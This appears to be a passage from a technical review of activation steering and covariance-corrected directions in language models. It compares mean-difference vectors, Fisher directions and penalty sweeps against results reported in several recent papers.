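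With the penalty along the Fisher direction, worst-group accuracy was about 61% for the linear classifier and 63% for the nonlinear one. It rose quickly as γ increased and stayed level between γ = 1 and γ = 2. Within that range, the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5 than at δ, while the linear one did not improve. Above γ = 2, the penalty began to suppress variation unrelated to the background, and accuracy fell. In a separate comparison, δ gave about 90% and the weights of a logistic probe about 80%.

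δ succeeds partly because of how the task is set up. Switching the background moves the activation by δ on average, which changes the output of a linear classifier with weights u by u·δ. Making u perpendicular to δ removes this average change, whereas making it perpendicular to Σ⁻¹δ generally does not. The plateau beyond δ is more informative because it doesn't follow from this algebra.

The Fisher direction may also have had a disadvantage unrelated to its angle. The penalty contains the average of (v·x)², so it is weaker along quiet directions. In the quiet-axis example, it would be nearly 300 times weaker along the Fisher direction than along δ for the same value of u·v. If the overall strength of the penalty was the same for every γ, as it was in the comparison with the logistic probe, some of the poor results may come from a penalty that was too weak. Comparing steering vectors of different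 lengths creates a similar problem.

The other disadvantage is sampling error. Fel and colleagues estimated the directions from 512 validation images, while the activations have 384 dimensions. With so little data, chance differences along the axes with the least variance can distort the Fisher direction far more than they distort δ.

### What the two sweeps have in common

Steering is meant to change the output, while the penalty is meant to keep the output from changing when the background does. But both work badly with a strong covariance correction and well over a broad range of directions near δ. For steering, this range usually lies just on the probe's side of δ. For the penalty, it starts at δ and continues towards the first principal component.

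The difference may come from how each experiment treats noisy axes. In the steering test, pushing along a noisy axis uses up the side-effect budget, so reducing that part of δ can help. The penalty has no such budget. Fel and colleagues argue that the penalty works best on directions the classifier would otherwise use, which tend to have high variance.

### Other ways of correcting a steering vector

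Other recent methods also adjust steering vectors with a covariance matrix, but they don't measure how steering changes across the full range from the probe to the mean difference. Gao and colleagues choose the ridge penalty for their steering probe by the probe's accuracy on validation examples. They compare text steered with the probe to text steered with another method's direction, but they don't test δ or other penalties. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) steers along a regularised Σ⁻¹δ and sets the amount of shrinkage with the Ledoit–Wolf formula. This formula is designed to estimate the covariance accurately, and the amount of shrinkage it gives may not be the best for steering.

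*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of a model that generates molecules, recommends a ridge penalty for reading chemical properties but not for steering, because the penalty may rotate the vector. In experiments on language models, however, this rotation turns the probe towards δ, which usually makes it steer better.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) report the most successful partial correction in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They measure δ from the average of all the concepts in a dataset to the target concept, then keep only the part of δ that lies in a small subspace where the target's activations vary much more than those of the other concepts. This projection can remove a component of δ but, unlike division by a variance, can't magnify a small one.

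In a test with ten concepts, about 90% of the training examples came from one group of topics. Without the projection, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction. With the projection, the score was 0.543 and the cosine was 0.07. The method used no information about the topics, yet it did nearly as well as removing the topic direction explicitly (0.583).

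It also beat the ordinary mean difference in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by 75% to 151% on AxBench. However, Xenos and colleagues tuned the subspace size and correction strength separately for each concept, and the ordinary mean difference has neither setting. With both settings fixed in advance, the method still scored higher in most cases, but slightly lower on personality traits in Gemma (76.5 against 77.2).

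### Choosing a direction

For steering, these results favour starting with δ, or a lightly corrected version of it, over choosing λ by AUROC. In Sadeghi and Becker's main runs, the direction at 100τ steered at least as well as δ in all six combinations. With matched texts, δ came within 8% of the chosen intermediate direction in four of the six, but in the other two the intermediate direction steered 31% and 87% better than δ. A few values of λ are therefore worth trying on held-out prompts, compared at equal side effects. The texts used to compute δ should also resemble the prompts to be steered, since matching them changed some results more than the choice of λ did.

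Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects on the next token of neutral sentences, not over whole answers, and a larger margin for the true answer needn't change which answer the model gives. Their truthfulness directions come from the same benchmark as the test questions. They didn't steer with trained logistic probes or with directions beyond δ, so we don't know whether the plateau from γ = 1 to γ = 2 also appears in steering. Fel and colleagues also penalise language models along δ, for instance to reduce flattery, but they varied γ only for the bird classifier.

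Both ranges are built from δ. Changing λ or γ reweights the components of δ only by their variance, so it can't single out features that merely accompany the concept. Neither study varied how well the training data separated the concept from such features.
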